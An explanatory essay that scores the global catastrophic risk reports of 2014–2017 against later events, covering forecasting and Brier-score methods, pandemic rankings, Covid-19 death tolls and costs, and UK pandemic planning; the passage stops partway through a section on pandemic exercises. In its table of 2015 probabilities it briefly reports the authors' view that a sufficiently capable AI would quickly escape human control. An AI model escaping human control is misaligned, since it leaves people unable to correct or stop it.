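# How the catastrophic risk reports of 2014–2017 have held up

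## The reports and how their claims can be scored

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Between 2014 and 2017, a small group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, wrote a series of reports on both for governments, foundations and the general public. The reports covered pandemics, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, nuclear war, extreme climate change and rarer hazards such as asteroids. As of December 2026, many of their claims can be checked against events, but others will take decades more to check.

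### Five reports from a small circle

The earliest report is *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a September 2014 policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, which was an Oxford research group on humanity's long-term prospects. Its seven authors included the institute's director, Nick Bostrom. The brief covers four technologies (synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence), explains why markets and politics leave their dangers under-regulated, and offers governments some first proposals. It names no outside sponsor.

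Two of the seven, Beckstead and Ord, presented much of the same material to the British government that year in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), a chapter in the evidence volume of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The Government Office for Science compiled the report for policymakers, legislators and business people, and the volume has a disclaimer that its contents are not government policy.

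In February 2015 the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation published a much longer work, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote it to get leaders to acknowledge a class of risks with "infinite" impact, meaning the end of civilisation or of human life, and to work together. They also gathered probabilities for as many of the twelve as they could. A year later the foundation backed a successor, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, in which Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) described how likely the various catastrophes were, how they affected one another and who ought to act. The threshold of a tenth of the world's population comes from this second report, and ScienceAlert, a science news site, quoted it when the report came out.

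The last report is *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, published in January 2017 by the Global Priorities Project, a policy group with close ties to the Future of Humanity Institute. Finland's foreign ministry funded the work. Three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals. With help from over 50 researchers and policymakers, the authors cut these to three: rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general.

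The five reports are not independent, because the same people worked on several of them. Owen Cotton-Barratt is an author of three. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote or co-wrote both 2014 texts and contributed to the 2015 one, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie contributed in 2015 and then co-wrote the two later reports. If these people shared a mistaken assumption, it is likely to appear in all five. Partly for this reason, surveys of AI researchers, official risk registers and the targets of particular projects from the same years are also put to the same tests here.

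### Where the numbers came from

Humans have never gone extinct, so the probability of extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and examined the methods behind them.

Some reports started from a historical record. Researchers can count past asteroid strikes or eruptions and turn the count into an annual rate, or they can multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain of events. These methods are often less objective than they look. In the dispute over laboratory work that makes influenza viruses more dangerous, two groups of scientists estimated the risk of a global pandemic with the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes. Their estimates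 differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Where no record exists, researchers usually ask people for their opinions. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or others, as did every source on artificial intelligence. Opinion is legitimate evidence, but people collect it with varying care. The reviewers rated the handling of uncertainty "very low" for individual judgements and "low" for ordinary surveys. They preferred structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. They also noted that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few of those who had published estimates showed any sign of having done it.

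They judged that the 2015 report lacked a transparent method for establishing its probabilities, despite a literature review and two expert workshops. Pamlin and Armstrong had openly acknowledged this, calling the figures placeholders and describing a range from rigorous calculation, for asteroids, to "guesstimates by interested experts", for AI. They gave 0.01% for an asteroid impact big enough to put civilisation at risk within a century. For AI they gave "0-10%", a range that includes both complete safety and one of the largest dangers on the list.

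Some of the best-known figures in these reports were second-hand. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Sebastian Farquhar, a co-author of the 2016 report, wrote in HuffPost that if that figure is right, a person is five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. But Stern used the figure to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future people, and Beard and colleagues list it among opinions offered without clear reasoning.

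The Future of Humanity Institute's brief follows a similar chain of reasoning. Participants surveyed at a 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of a technological global catastrophe in the next century above 10%. The brief spreads that 10% evenly over the hundred years, assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation, and concludes that insurance against it is worth at least $200 billion a year. The survey's organisers had advised taking its results "with a grain of salt".

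Beckstead and Ord were more careful in the chapter for the British government. They reported a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, then gave four reasons not to take its probabilities at face value. AI researchers are experts in building systems but have no special skill at forecasting how those systems will affect society. Predictions about AI have a mixed record. The probabilities reflect the respondents' personal confidence rather than objective chance. Only 29 of the 100 researchers replied.

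### Six kinds of claim

The reports contain several sorts of statement, and evidence bears on each in its own way.

According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, the 2016 report ranked natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats of the following five years. Such a ranking gains support if the hazards near the top strike, or nearly strike, more often than those near the bottom, and loses support if the order is reversed. No event since 2016 has killed a tenth of humanity, so the ranking can only be compared with smaller events and near misses. Using them to judge the ranking requires assuming that the catastrophes themselves would follow the same order.

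Numerical probabilities are the most exact claims in the reports but among the hardest to test, because testing them requires comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened over many forecasts. The arithmetic is below.

Dates are easier to score, as long as the forecaster has specified the event. The median respondent in the survey that Beckstead and Ord reported gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Each forecast can be scored as a probability once its date has passed, or sooner if high-level machine intelligence arrives first. Only the 2024 date has passed.

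Claims about price trends are the easiest to score. The 2017 report described the cost of the technology for engineering pathogens as "falling rapidly". Sellers publish prices every year, so this claim can be checked repeatedly. Continued falls support it, and a plateau counts against it. The scorer's main task is to choose in advance which price to follow, since the prices of short DNA fragments and whole genes can move differently.

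Most of what the five reports contain about institutions is recommendation ("governments should"), and a recommendation that nobody follows is not a failed forecast. The official documents of the period contain promises that can fail, such as a fund's published payout rules or a project's target date. The reports themselves contain one promise, Pamlin and Armstrong's statement that the next phase of their project would refine the placeholder probabilities with expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations. Five years later, Beard and colleagues were still recommending that the foundation use a structured method if it ever sought to update the research.

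The remaining claims, and the most common in the reports, are conditional: they state what will follow if something else happens first. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that synthetic biology, "if more widely accessible", would let terrorist groups make pathogens more dangerous than smallpox. The Global Priorities Project cited a survey in which experts gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, a period that begins only once human-level AI exists. Such a claim fails if the condition is met and the consequence does not follow. Until then, evidence that the condition is getting closer shows only that a test of the claim is getting closer. Some conditions are also so loosely worded that the claim cannot be tested. The 2014 brief calls it plausible that "once the technology is here" a single undetected terrorist group could build and release engineered pathogens.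 If "here" means "usable by small groups", the sentence is true by definition.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

To score a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision resolution, and it should follow a rule fixed as far as possible in advance. The survey behind those AI dates defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can practise most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. A system that can draft contracts and write software but cannot fit a pipe may or may not qualify, depending on how one counts professions. Other surveys used other definitions, so the same machine could resolve one survey's question and leave another's open.

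Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

If the forecast is 10% and the event does not happen, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.01. If the event does happen, the gap is 0.9 and the score is 0.81. The table compares four forecasters on the same ten events, one of which occurs.

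| Probability given to each event | Score for each event that does not happen | Score for the one that does | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.130 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

One event in ten happened, so the forecaster who gave 10% rightly gets a better Brier score than the one who gave 1%, though the difference is less than 0.01. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, a tenfold difference in risk is enormous.

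If a forecaster gives a probability of *q* to events that happen with frequency *p*, the average Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term penalizes bad calibration and is zero when *q* equals *p*. The second, which theorists call refinement, is smaller when the forecaster sorts events into those that nearly always happen and those that nearly never do. An example in *Calibeating* (2022), a theoretical paper on forecasting, shows why both terms matter. Rain falls every other day. One forecaster gives 100% and 0% on the right days, and another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Scoring calibration alone would therefore reward forecasters who never commit themselves, so it is a little worrying that Pamlin and Armstrong arrived at the same figure, 5%,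 for nuclear war, extreme climate change, a global pandemic and "unknown consequences".

A single outcome cannot refute a probability unless that probability was 0% or 100%, but it can favour one forecaster over another. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the event happening favours the first expert by a factor of ten, while the event not happening favours the second by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 against 0.90). Years without the event are therefore weak evidence. Someone who makes twenty sound, independent forecasts of 10% will still see none of the events happen about 12% of the time. It takes 29 such forecasts before seeing no events would be surprising at the usual one-in-twenty standard, and 299 if each forecast is 1%.

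Forecasts for a whole century are even harder to score. If the 5% for nuclear war is spread evenly over its hundred years, the chance of such a war between February 2015 and December 2026 is about 0.6%. There has been no such war, as both the authors and someone who thought the risk was ten times smaller should have expected. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts of it. Carl Sagan observed that apocalyptic predictions do not lend themselves to experimental verification.

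One way around the long wait is to trust people who do well on short-term questions. But Beard and colleagues note that the accuracy of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in scored tournaments, fell markedly on questions more than 12 months ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly cautions that good calibration on an AI benchmark question due next year may not carry over to a vague question due in decades.

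Another substitute is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another, as a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the XPT, did. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who predicted them worst put it at 7%. For subject experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The lower estimates are not necessarily better informed, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone whose own estimate is far from the crowd's will therefore predict the crowd badly, whether or not the crowd is right.

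### The scoring rules

Four rules follow from all this.

1. A claim counts in its original wording, from the document that first made it. Small changes matter. The 2014 brief has experts "widely" recognising its scenarios as "significant risks"; in the chapter for the British government the same scenarios are "potential low-probability high-impact events".
2. The deadline is the one that the forecasters stated. Where they stated none, nobody gets to supply one for them afterwards.
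3. The outcome is the state of the world by December 2026.
4. A claim whose deadline or condition still lies ahead gets a separate verdict, "not yet due". Evidence about whether it is on course goes beside that verdict and does not replace it.

People may also have prevented a predicted disaster by heeding the warning. Beard and colleagues interpret most risk estimates as assuming that the world will keep protecting itself about as much as before, and suspect that this generally makes the estimates too high. Prevention is a fair defence of a failed forecast only where the record shows that somebody acted on the warning, because otherwise it could excuse any forecast.

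Hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable after they happen than they were beforehand. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, any earlier paragraph about pandemics can seem prescient. The 2015 report gave pandemics one of its twelve chapters, between ecological catastrophe and global system collapse. The September 2014 brief treated distributed manufacturing, the making of goods (and possibly weapons) without central factories, as prominently as synthetic biology and AI. Beckstead and Ord's chapter of the same year and the 2017 list of leading risks both omit it, and hardly anyone now considers it when judging the brief. Reading each claim next to the others that the same people made at the same time counters this bias.

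Choosing only the misses distorts the record just as badly. The forecaster described above gave ten events a 10% chance each, and one of them happened. The forecaster's score is 0.81 if only that event is counted, 0.01 if only the other nine are counted, and 0.09 if all ten are counted. A score of 0.09 is the best possible for anyone who gave all ten events the same probability.

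## Estimates of how likely and how costly a pandemic would be

In spring 2016, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues placed a natural pandemic among the most likely global catastrophes of the next five years. Covid-19 broke out less than four years later, but it killed far fewer people than their definition of a catastrophe requires. The probabilities and cost estimates that other experts published at about the same time measure different things, so each has to be judged separately.

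### The five-year ranking

According to ScienceAlert's coverage when the report came out, it ranked natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as the risks most likely to strike within five years. Catastrophic climate change, disruption from AI and failed geoengineering (large technical schemes against global warming, which might backfire) were serious but less likely over that period. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and "unknown risks" came last. Gizmodo reported the same ranking and thought it mostly right.

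A ranking of hazards does not show how likely any of them is. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the authors, addressed likelihood in an interview with The Atlantic, which Symons quoted on the BioEdge site. Farquhar said the authors did not expect any of the catastrophes to happen in any given ten-year period: "They might—but, on balance, they probably won't." As Farquhar expected, no catastrophe of that size occurred in the ten years after publication, which ended in spring 2026.

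That was an easy forecast to get right. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) counted only two events in history that had killed a tenth of the world's population, both pandemics. They are presumably the Justinian Plague, which began in 541 and killed up to 17% according to Gizmodo, and the Black Death of the fourteenth century, which killed about 20% according to ScienceAlert. Two such events in almost 1,500 years is about one every 740 years. At that rate, the chance of another is 0.7% in five years, 1.3% in ten and 13% in a century. The rate is crude, because starting the count in a plague year raises it, and medicine and travel have changed greatly since those plagues. Still, someone who put the ten-year chance at 1.3% and someone who put it at 10% could both have told The Atlantic that it probably wouldn't happen, and one decade without such a pandemic is only weak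 evidence for choosing between them.

The most quoted number in the 2016 report, the Stern Review's 0.1% annual chance of extinction, was discredited as an estimate within a month of publication. It was the source of the report's car-crash comparison. According to Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, the body of the report said Stern had "suggested" the figure, but a full-page quotation in large type called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic built an article on it. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had merely assumed the number for a model, the Global Priorities Project published an erratum and got The Atlantic to correct its text. The correction mistakenly gave the annual chance as .01 instead of .001.

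Sandman recalled a similar case from 2004. An economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had put hypothetical assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer model, which produced an estimate of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Newspapers reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

### Covid-19 against the 10% threshold

Official counts of Covid-19 deaths are too low, because many people died untested and many countries register deaths poorly. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number beyond what would be expected from earlier years. The World Health Organization put them at 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the Covid-19 deaths governments had reported. The Economist's statistical model, which also covers later years, has a central estimate of roughly 27 million.

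The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020, so a tenth of them is 780 million.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the 2016 report | 780 million (in 2020) | 10% |
| Influenza, 1918–19 | 50–100 million | 3–7% |
| Covid-19, WHO estimate for 2020–21 | 14.9 million | 0.19% |
| Covid-19, The Economist's longer estimate | about 27 million | 0.35% |

The threshold of 780 million deaths is 52 times the first estimate of Covid-19's death toll and 29 times the second. The definition also includes events of "comparable impact", but none of the pandemic's other effects were comparable to the loss of that many lives.

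Even the 1918 influenza probably fell short. The range in the table comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong), which gave 50 to 100 million deaths and about 500 million infections, a third of the world's population at the time. ScienceAlert put the toll at 3–5% of the population, and *These Are The Biggest Threats To The Future Of Humanity* (Davis, 2016) put it at up to 5%. Gizmodo's 10% is the outlier. A pandemic that killed the same share of today's population would still kill at least 250 million people, far more than Covid-19 did.

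The ranking does fairly well when judged on smaller events. One of the three hazards in the top group produced Covid-19, the deadliest respiratory pandemic in a century, while none of the three in the middle group produced anything comparable. Scientists still dispute whether the virus passed to people from animals or through a laboratory, but the top group included pandemics of both natural and engineered origin. The third hazard in that group, nuclear war, did not happen, although Benedict, Kane and colleagues (2021) judged in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* that new weapons and doctrines had made the use of nuclear arms more likely than at any time since the 1950s.

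This is weak evidence of skill. A random split of the same six hazards into two groups of three would have put the one that struck in the top group half the time. The choice of pandemics was not unusual either. Pamlin and Armstrong noted that a global pandemic had come top in a December 2013 poll of the insurance industry. They also listed influenza pandemics that killed around a million people or more in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 1968. Four in 127 years gives about a 15% chance of one in any five-year period, so someone could have put pandemics at the top using the historical record alone.

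Using Covid-19 to judge claims about a catastrophe 30 to 50 times larger also requires knowing how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that deaths in past epidemics tend to follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would allow, and gave an exponent of 0.26. If that exponent describes the chance of exceeding a given death toll, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only 45% rarer, and between 36% and 42% of epidemics at least as deadly as Covid-19 would kill 780 million people or more. With an exponent of 1, the share falls to 2–3%. They warned that anyone estimating this tail has only a few data points. Covid-19 adds one more, but its death toll was far below those the catastrophe reports were about.

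### What the 2015 probabilities measured

Pamlin and Armstrong gave each hazard two probabilities, usually over a hundred years. The higher one is for reaching the "infinite threshold", an impact big enough to set off a chain of events that could lead first to the collapse of civilisation and later to something irreversible. They defined collapse as a drastic and lasting worldwide fall in population and in political and economic complexity. The lower probability is for "infinite impact", in which civilisation never recovers or everyone dies. The last column below is the lower probability divided by the higher, which gives the chance that a catastrophe that crosses the threshold leads to infinite impact.

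| Hazard | Crosses the threshold within 100 years | Infinite impact within 100 years | Implied chance that a crossing ends in infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | close to certain |

The authors reasoned that a pandemic kills people but leaves roads, power stations and farmland intact, so the survivors could rebuild. They thought an AI capable of crossing the threshold would probably escape human control very quickly, so they gave it the same range in both columns. The engineered pathogens they discussed under synthetic biology fall in between. On these figures, a pandemic is five times as likely as synthetic biology to cross the threshold, but a hundredth as likely to end civilisation for good.

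The pandemic chapter looked for estimates of the chance of a pandemic that could kill two billion people or more, and found "very few". Two billion was over a quarter of humanity, a larger share than either the Justinian Plague or the Black Death killed on the estimates above, and 74 to 134 times the death toll of Covid-19. The chapter's 5% figure is the chance of a pandemic on that unprecedented scale in the next century, not of any global pandemic, so the arrival of Covid-19 within five years does not show that it badly underestimated the danger. The chapter recognises that ordinary pandemics occur every few decades.

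If anything, 5% looks high. The historical rate above is 13% a century for a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population, and one that kills more than a quarter should be much rarer. The works that Pamlin and Armstrong cited for the 5% don't establish whether it is right. Several deal with influenza, one with the spread of the MERS coronavirus from mass gatherings in Saudi Arabia, and another, a 2007 article by Sandman, with how to talk about the worst case in a flu pandemic. Pamlin and Armstrong conceded that most existing estimates were for milder pandemics, and did not show how they got from those to 5%.

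The other two figures have less evidence behind them. The report describes the estimates for synthetic biology as based on possible use in war. According to the report, the only probabilities for AI came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI", and it cites a blog post that had collected opinions. It also cites the 2008 Oxford conference survey for synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and "unknown consequences", and has no other source for the last of these. Because four of the twelve hazards share this one small survey, their probabilities should not count as four separate pieces of evidence.

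None of these estimates is due for scoring until 2115. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, as for the 0.6% chance of nuclear war, the chance by December 2026 is 0.6% for a pandemic, 0.1% for synthetic biology and at most 1.2% for AI. None of these risks has crossed the threshold.

Their account of how a pandemic would unfold is easier to check, and most of it has held up. They expected the damage to civilisation to come from the deaths and from "policy responses", through disrupted politics, economic dislocation and broken trade, with physical infrastructure left intact, which is a fair description of 2020. They named the speed of emergency medical research as one of the five factors that would matter most, and foresaw that variants of the pathogen might trouble people for years. They also thought the first survivors would probably be resistant to the infection, but later variants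 of the Covid-19 virus reinfected people in large numbers.

### Average losses and the bill for one pandemic

Economists in 2016 asked what pandemics cost in an average year. This expected annual loss is calculated by multiplying each possible pandemic's yearly probability by its cost and adding up the results. A pandemic with a 1% chance of happening each year and a cost of $6 trillion adds $60 billion to the total. Actual losses are close to zero in almost every year and reach trillions of dollars once in a long while.

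*The Neglected Dimension of Global Security*, a January 2016 report from a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, estimated that pandemics would cost about $60 billion a year in lost economic output, or about $6 trillion over a century. The commission called the estimate conservative and used it to argue for spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness.

In *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put the expected cost of pandemic influenza at $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of the world's income. Most of the gap between this estimate and the commission's comes from the value they placed on deaths. Lost income makes up about $80 billion of the total, not far from the commission's number. The other $490 billion is the value of more than 700,000 expected deaths a year, based on what people will pay to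 reduce their own risk of dying.

Pandemic influenza kills no one in a typical year, but an average of 700,000 deaths a year is plausible if the period includes the 1918 pandemic. Over a hundred years, that average adds up to 70 million deaths, which is within the range usually given for 1918 alone. The pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 together killed perhaps two or three million people, which hardly changes the average.

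The usual source for the cost of Covid-19 is the International Monetary Fund. In January 2022 it projected that the world would lose about $13.8 trillion in output by the end of 2024, compared with the growth it had forecast before the virus appeared. The projection predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it excludes the cost of the war, but it depends on the earlier growth forecasts having been sound.

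The IMF's figure of $13.8 trillion for Covid-19 equals 230 years of losses at the commission's average of $60 billion a year. One such event does not prove the average wrong, because that depends on how often such events occur. If a pandemic as expensive as Covid-19 occurs once in 230 years, those pandemics alone account for the whole $60 billion. If one occurs every century, they account for $138 billion a year, before adding smaller outbreaks or truly catastrophic ones. The commission's estimate was therefore probably too low by a factor of two or more. This conclusion does not depend on the exact cost of Covid-19, because even half of the IMF's figure is more than the commission expected pandemics to cost in a century.

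Fan, Jamison and Summers's estimate has held up better, partly because it included the value of lives lost. Dividing their annual loss of $490 billion by 700,000 deaths a year gives about $700,000 a death. At that value, the excess deaths from Covid-19 cost between $10 trillion and $19 trillion, and the pandemic as a whole cost between $24 trillion and $33 trillion. One such pandemic per century would cost an average of $240 billion to $330 billion a year. That is around half of their annual total, and rarer, worse pandemics could account for the rest. The calculation is rough because Covid-19 killed mainly older people and the value economists give to a death varies with age and national income.

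Strictly speaking, though, the economists' estimate is untested, because it covers only influenza and there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A coronavirus caused Covid-19, so its cost falls outside the estimate. Adding the risk of coronavirus pandemics to that of influenza would make the expected annual loss from all pandemics higher than any of these economists calculated.

### Later assessments

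In the foreword to the 2021 volume by Benedict and colleagues, Jens Orback, executive director of the Global Challenges Foundation, wrote that five years after the first annual report the world was living through "the worst pandemic in a century". Orback did not claim the ranking as a success or compare the death toll with the 10% threshold. The foreword is mostly about cooperation. Orback wrote that scientists had worked together well, but that the pandemic had not brought the hoped-for new era of cooperation among governments, and that critics accused rich countries of hoarding vaccines. Pamlin and Armstrong had suggested in 2015 that small pandemic scares could improve global coordination, but by Orback's account even a large pandemic had not improved it much.

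The foundation also moved pandemics to a different category. In 2015 it listed them with nuclear war and climate change as "current" risks, which human development had brought about. In 2021 it listed them with asteroids and supervolcanoes as natural catastrophes, whose origin is largely beyond human control but whose scale is not. The editors acknowledged that the boundaries blur, and that synthetic biology could count as a risk of its own, as a factor in biological warfare or as a possible cause of engineered pandemics. The category matters for forecasting because the historical rate is a reasonable guide if pandemics are natural events, but too low if people are making them more likely. Orback thought the destruction of nature was raising the rate by helping viruses jump from animals to humans.

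More recent official work leans the same way but gives no probability. RAND (2024), an American research institute, assessed six threats under the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The UN's *Global Risk Report* ranks "New Pandemic" twelfth, with an importance score of 32.1, just behind "Biorisks" at 32.3 and well behind inaction on climate change, which leads with 37.2. Because the ranking is by importance rather than likelihood, twelfth place does not contradict the 2016 ranking. It also can't be used to work out whether the next century's pandemics will cost an average of $60 billion a year or several times that, which requires a yearly probability.

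## The pandemic that governments planned for

The British government did have a yearly probability, though only for influenza. In July 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people in the UK. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) quotes the briefing. It is the first report of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, and covers how well the country had prepared. No flu pandemic has started since the briefing. This is consistent with the 3% estimate, which implied a 77% chance of reaching December 2026 without one. The government did much worse on other diseases.

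### Two kinds of disease

The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015), published that March, was the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that might occur within five years. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) followed that September. Both editions separate pandemic influenza from "emerging infectious diseases", meaning infections that doctors have only recently recognised or that have become more common in some place or group over the past 20 years.

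For each kind, the government described a reasonable worst case, "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". The influenza figures hardly changed. Half the population might catch the disease, and 20,000 to 750,000 people might die. For emerging diseases, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) gave "around 2,000 people infected" and "some 100 additional deaths". In 2017 the Cabinet Office changed these figures to "several thousand people experiencing symptoms" and "up to 100 fatalities". The classified worst cases, which Hallett set out, were somewhat higher.

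| Document | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Classified assessment, 2014 | 750,000 deaths | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
| Public register, March 2015 | 20,000–750,000 deaths | some 100 deaths, around 2,000 infected |
| Classified assessment, 2016 | 750,000 deaths | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| Public register, September 2017 | 20,000–750,000 deaths | up to 100 deaths, several thousand ill |
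| Classified assessment, 2019 | 820,000 deaths | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

The public saw a milder worst case than ministers did. The 2017 register gave a maximum of 100 deaths, just below the lowest figure in the classified range from the year before.

By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 was 225,668, more than 2,000 times the figure in either register. That total was well within the range for influenza and almost equal to the 228,000 deaths from the 1918 flu, when the population was smaller. The 2015 register's five-year period ended on 27 March 2020, four days after the government ordered people to stay at home. By then Covid-19 had killed well over 100 people in the UK, so deaths exceeded the figure in both registers within the periods they covered.

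Officials meant these worst cases to be read as "a scenario, not a prediction", so it is fair not to treat 750,000 flu deaths as a forecast. But planners also use a worst case to judge how much they need to be ready for, and the non-flu case was too small by a factor of 2,000.

The registers did better on likelihood. In 2017 the Cabinet Office judged that an emerging disease was less likely to spread within the UK than a flu pandemic. That fits Hallett's list of past outbreaks, which has five influenza pandemics since 1918 and two pandemics of other new diseases, HIV and Covid-19. HIV had killed more than 25,000 people in the UK, though over four decades, so an emerging disease had already caused far more than 100 deaths. The 2015 statement that a new disease was unlikely to spread to the UK is harder to defend, because Ebola and two coronavirus diseases, SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome)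 and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), had all caused cases there by then.

### Where the 100 deaths came from

The classified sheet for 2014, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), shows how officials calculated the scenario's death toll. They allowed for 2,000 cases, applied a fatality rate of up to 10% based on SARS worldwide, and arrived at a maximum of 200 deaths. This was a serious outbreak by the standards of SARS, with about a quarter as many cases in the UK alone as the 8,096 recorded globally in 2002–03.

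Covid-19 was less deadly than the disease in the scenario but spread much further. The UK recorded about 22 million cases, 11,000 times as many as officials had allowed for. About 1% of those people died, a tenth of the SARS rate, so the death toll was about 1,100 times the planned maximum. Hallett's list of outbreaks marks symptomless infection as widespread for Covid-19 but not for SARS. Symptomless infection makes control much harder because contact tracers have to find people who don't know they are infected.

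Officials had the type of disease right. The main scenario for an emerging disease in the 2019 sheet, another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), was a respiratory coronavirus. They thought it might resemble the MERS outbreak in South Korea in 2015 or cause a global outbreak like that of SARS in 2003.

The influenza and coronavirus scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. For influenza, officials estimated deaths assuming that nobody tried to stop the virus. For the emerging disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, and nobody wrote a scenario in which contact tracing failed to contain a new disease. The gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 therefore partly reflects an assumption that the response would work.

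The 2014 and 2016 assessments relied on 2013 advice from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health. The committee said that another outbreak of an emerging disease was likely, but that it could not otherwise estimate the likelihood or impact. The department nonetheless used SARS as its only model, which Hallett called a significant error.

A coronavirus pandemic would have met the government's likelihood threshold for the 2014 and 2016 assessments, which excluded risks with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening in five years. The "Russian flu" of 1889–94, which killed about a million people, may have been caused by a coronavirus rather than influenza. If it was, one such pandemic in about 125 years implies roughly a 4% chance in five years, or 800 times the threshold. Even if the coronavirus theory had only a one-in-ten chance of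 being right, the probability would still have been 80 times the threshold.

### One plan for every pandemic

Officials assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics, rather than writing more scenarios. The country's only pandemic strategy was the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 2011, and the phrase in use was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

The strategy planned for half the population falling ill and, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people dying, or about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It held that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. Hallett's main objection is that the strategy did not consider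 suppression, which means cutting transmission enough to shrink the epidemic.

Hancock told the inquiry that this fatalism was a much bigger error than preparing for flu instead of a coronavirus. He had a motive to blame the document, which predated his appointment in July 2018, and he had left it in place for the 18 months before the pandemic. But his argument is sound, because the country would have been just as short of ways to slow a flu virus as dangerous as Covid-19. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed. He accepted that the government had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when all else fails.

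The strategy never faced a proper test because the government in effect abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

The government rehearsed both of its scenarios in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated an outbreak of MERS. According to Public Health England (2016), then the country's public health agency, the Department of Health commissioned it because the Chief Medical Officer was worried about England's ability to cope with a large outbreak. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts, which was tiny by the standards of 2020. Duncan Selbie, who ran the agency, told the inquiry that "large scale" in this context had meant a few hundred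 cases.

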